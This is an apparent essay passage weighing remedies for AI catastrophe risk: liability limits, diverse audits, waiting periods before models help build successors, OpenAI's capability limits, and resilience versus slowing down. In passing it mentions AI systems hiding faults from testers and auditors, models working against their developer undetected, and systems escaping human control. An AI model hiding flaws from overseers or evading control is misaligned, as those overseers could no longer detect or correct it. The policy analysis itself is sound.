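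After the break-in, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies tried to address the competitive problem in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta signed the letter, but it didn't commit anyone to slow down.

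The letter may be valuable because it shows each company that its competitors are worried too. Astral Codex Ten quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who sees two coordination problems behind the letter. American companies fear one another, and the United States as a whole fears that China would carry on. If each American company would stop as long as the others did, a US law could solve the first problem. An agreement with China would also need a way for each country to check that the other was complying.

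### Remedies for lapses

If accidents happen because people fall short of common practice, the obvious remedies are better operating practice, audits and liability. In Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei proposes, among other things, keeping companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take due care, even if they complied with AI regulations. A company then couldn't defend a careless decision just by showing that no rule forbade it.

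Liability gives too little protection against catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a precaution costs $100 million and removes a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm worth $10 trillion. On average it prevents $1 billion of harm, ten times its cost. But a company worth $500 billion can lose at most $500 billion, so the precaution saves it only

$500 billion / 10,000 = $50 million

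in expected liability. A company that thought only about its own money would not take the precaution, even if the courts worked perfectly. Compulsory insurance or a direct legal duty to take the precaution could close some of this gap.

A developer that did what its competitors do also has a good defence if a court asks whether it took due care. Lawmakers could instead make companies pay for harm however careful they had been, which would cover some of the cases described by the hard-problem position. That rule would be hard to apply to gradual disempowerment, where thousands of firms each contribute a little.

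Auditors can catch a company that skipped a test, but a system that hides its faults from testers could hide them from auditors too.

### Remedies for shared causes

If a single cause can defeat several barriers at once, developers need barriers that fail for different reasons. OpenAI's four assessors are a step toward this. Apollo, for example, will examine whether models could work against the company without being detected, while Goodfire will study what happens inside them during training. One method might reveal a fault that the other misses, although both depend on OpenAI for access.

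Some of the developers' remedies could increase their dependence on AI. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the defending models come from the same training process as the models they watch, they may share a blind spot. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is replacing outside software with programs that Claude helps to write. This reduces the company's exposure to flaws in other people's software, but Claude could make similar mistakes in many of the new programs.

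There are still good reasons to use AI for this work. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and people alone would probably have needed far longer. But independent review takes money and time, and a company would have to pay for a competitor's model or human reviewers to do a job that its own model already appears to do well.

### Remedies for normal use

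If competent, normal behaviour is the danger, somebody has to change normal practice. Amodei proposes a 60-to-90-day wait before a company may use a much more capable model to help build its successors, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. Lifland's group estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These figures come from the group's own model, and the group calls them highly uncertain.

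OpenAI published a different plan on the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, which supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Diario TI, OpenAI thinks even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its intelligence went too far beyond what people could understand. This is a notable concession from a leading developer to the view that catastrophe can follow from ordinary deployment. But the plan relies on agreement between laboratories, and doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a laboratory that crossed it.

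Both plans apply to the companies that build the most capable models, so neither would stop a hundred firms from handing their work to models already on the market. Slower progress would give those firms more time to notice a problem, but limiting what they delegate would require other rules, such as a requirement to keep enough trained people to do the work without AI. Such a rule would cost every firm money each year to guard against a harm that might never happen.

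### More resilience or more time?

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience. They argue partly that nobody can predict which harms AI will cause, so society should strengthen the defences and institutions that would limit many kinds of damage. In the grain example, countries could keep food reserves, and firms could keep buyers who know how to trade without the software. These measures would help whether the cause was a careless developer, a hidden fault or forty sensible purchasing systems acting together, so people could fund them without first settling this dispute.

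The main objection is that resilience protects people only from damage that leaves them able to recover. Food reserves can feed a country through a bad year, but they don't help with a permanent loss of control. Reserves and spare staff also look wasteful until somebody needs them, so a government may fail to build resilience for the same reason it fails to prevent the harm.

The case for slowing down is that safety work needs time to catch up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that spending more on preventing risks isn't enough if the models' abilities improve faster than the precautions. But he opposes a full pause because he thinks it isn't feasible, would delay great benefits such as cures for diseases, and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

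Astral Codex Ten doubts that one company's restraint would accomplish much. It guesses that removing any single company would slow the field by less than 10%, and might even speed it up if the company's researchers and computing power went to a rival. Lifland accepts that China is an obstacle but draws the opposite conclusion from Amodei. He thinks the slowdown must last many years, far longer than the US lead, which Amodei puts at six to twelve months. So he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to seek an international agreement. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead.

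The formula for warning time suggests that the better remedy depends on how bad the first warning is. With the same doubling time of four months, a warning a thousandth as bad as the catastrophe gives people about 40 months. Halving the pace of AI makes d eight months and raises that to about 80. Making society able to survive ten times as much harm raises C tenfold but adds only about 13 months. If the first warning would itself have been the catastrophe, however, halving the pace postpones it without giving anyone time to react afterwards. The extra resilience would make it survivable and give people about 13 months to prevent a worse disaster.
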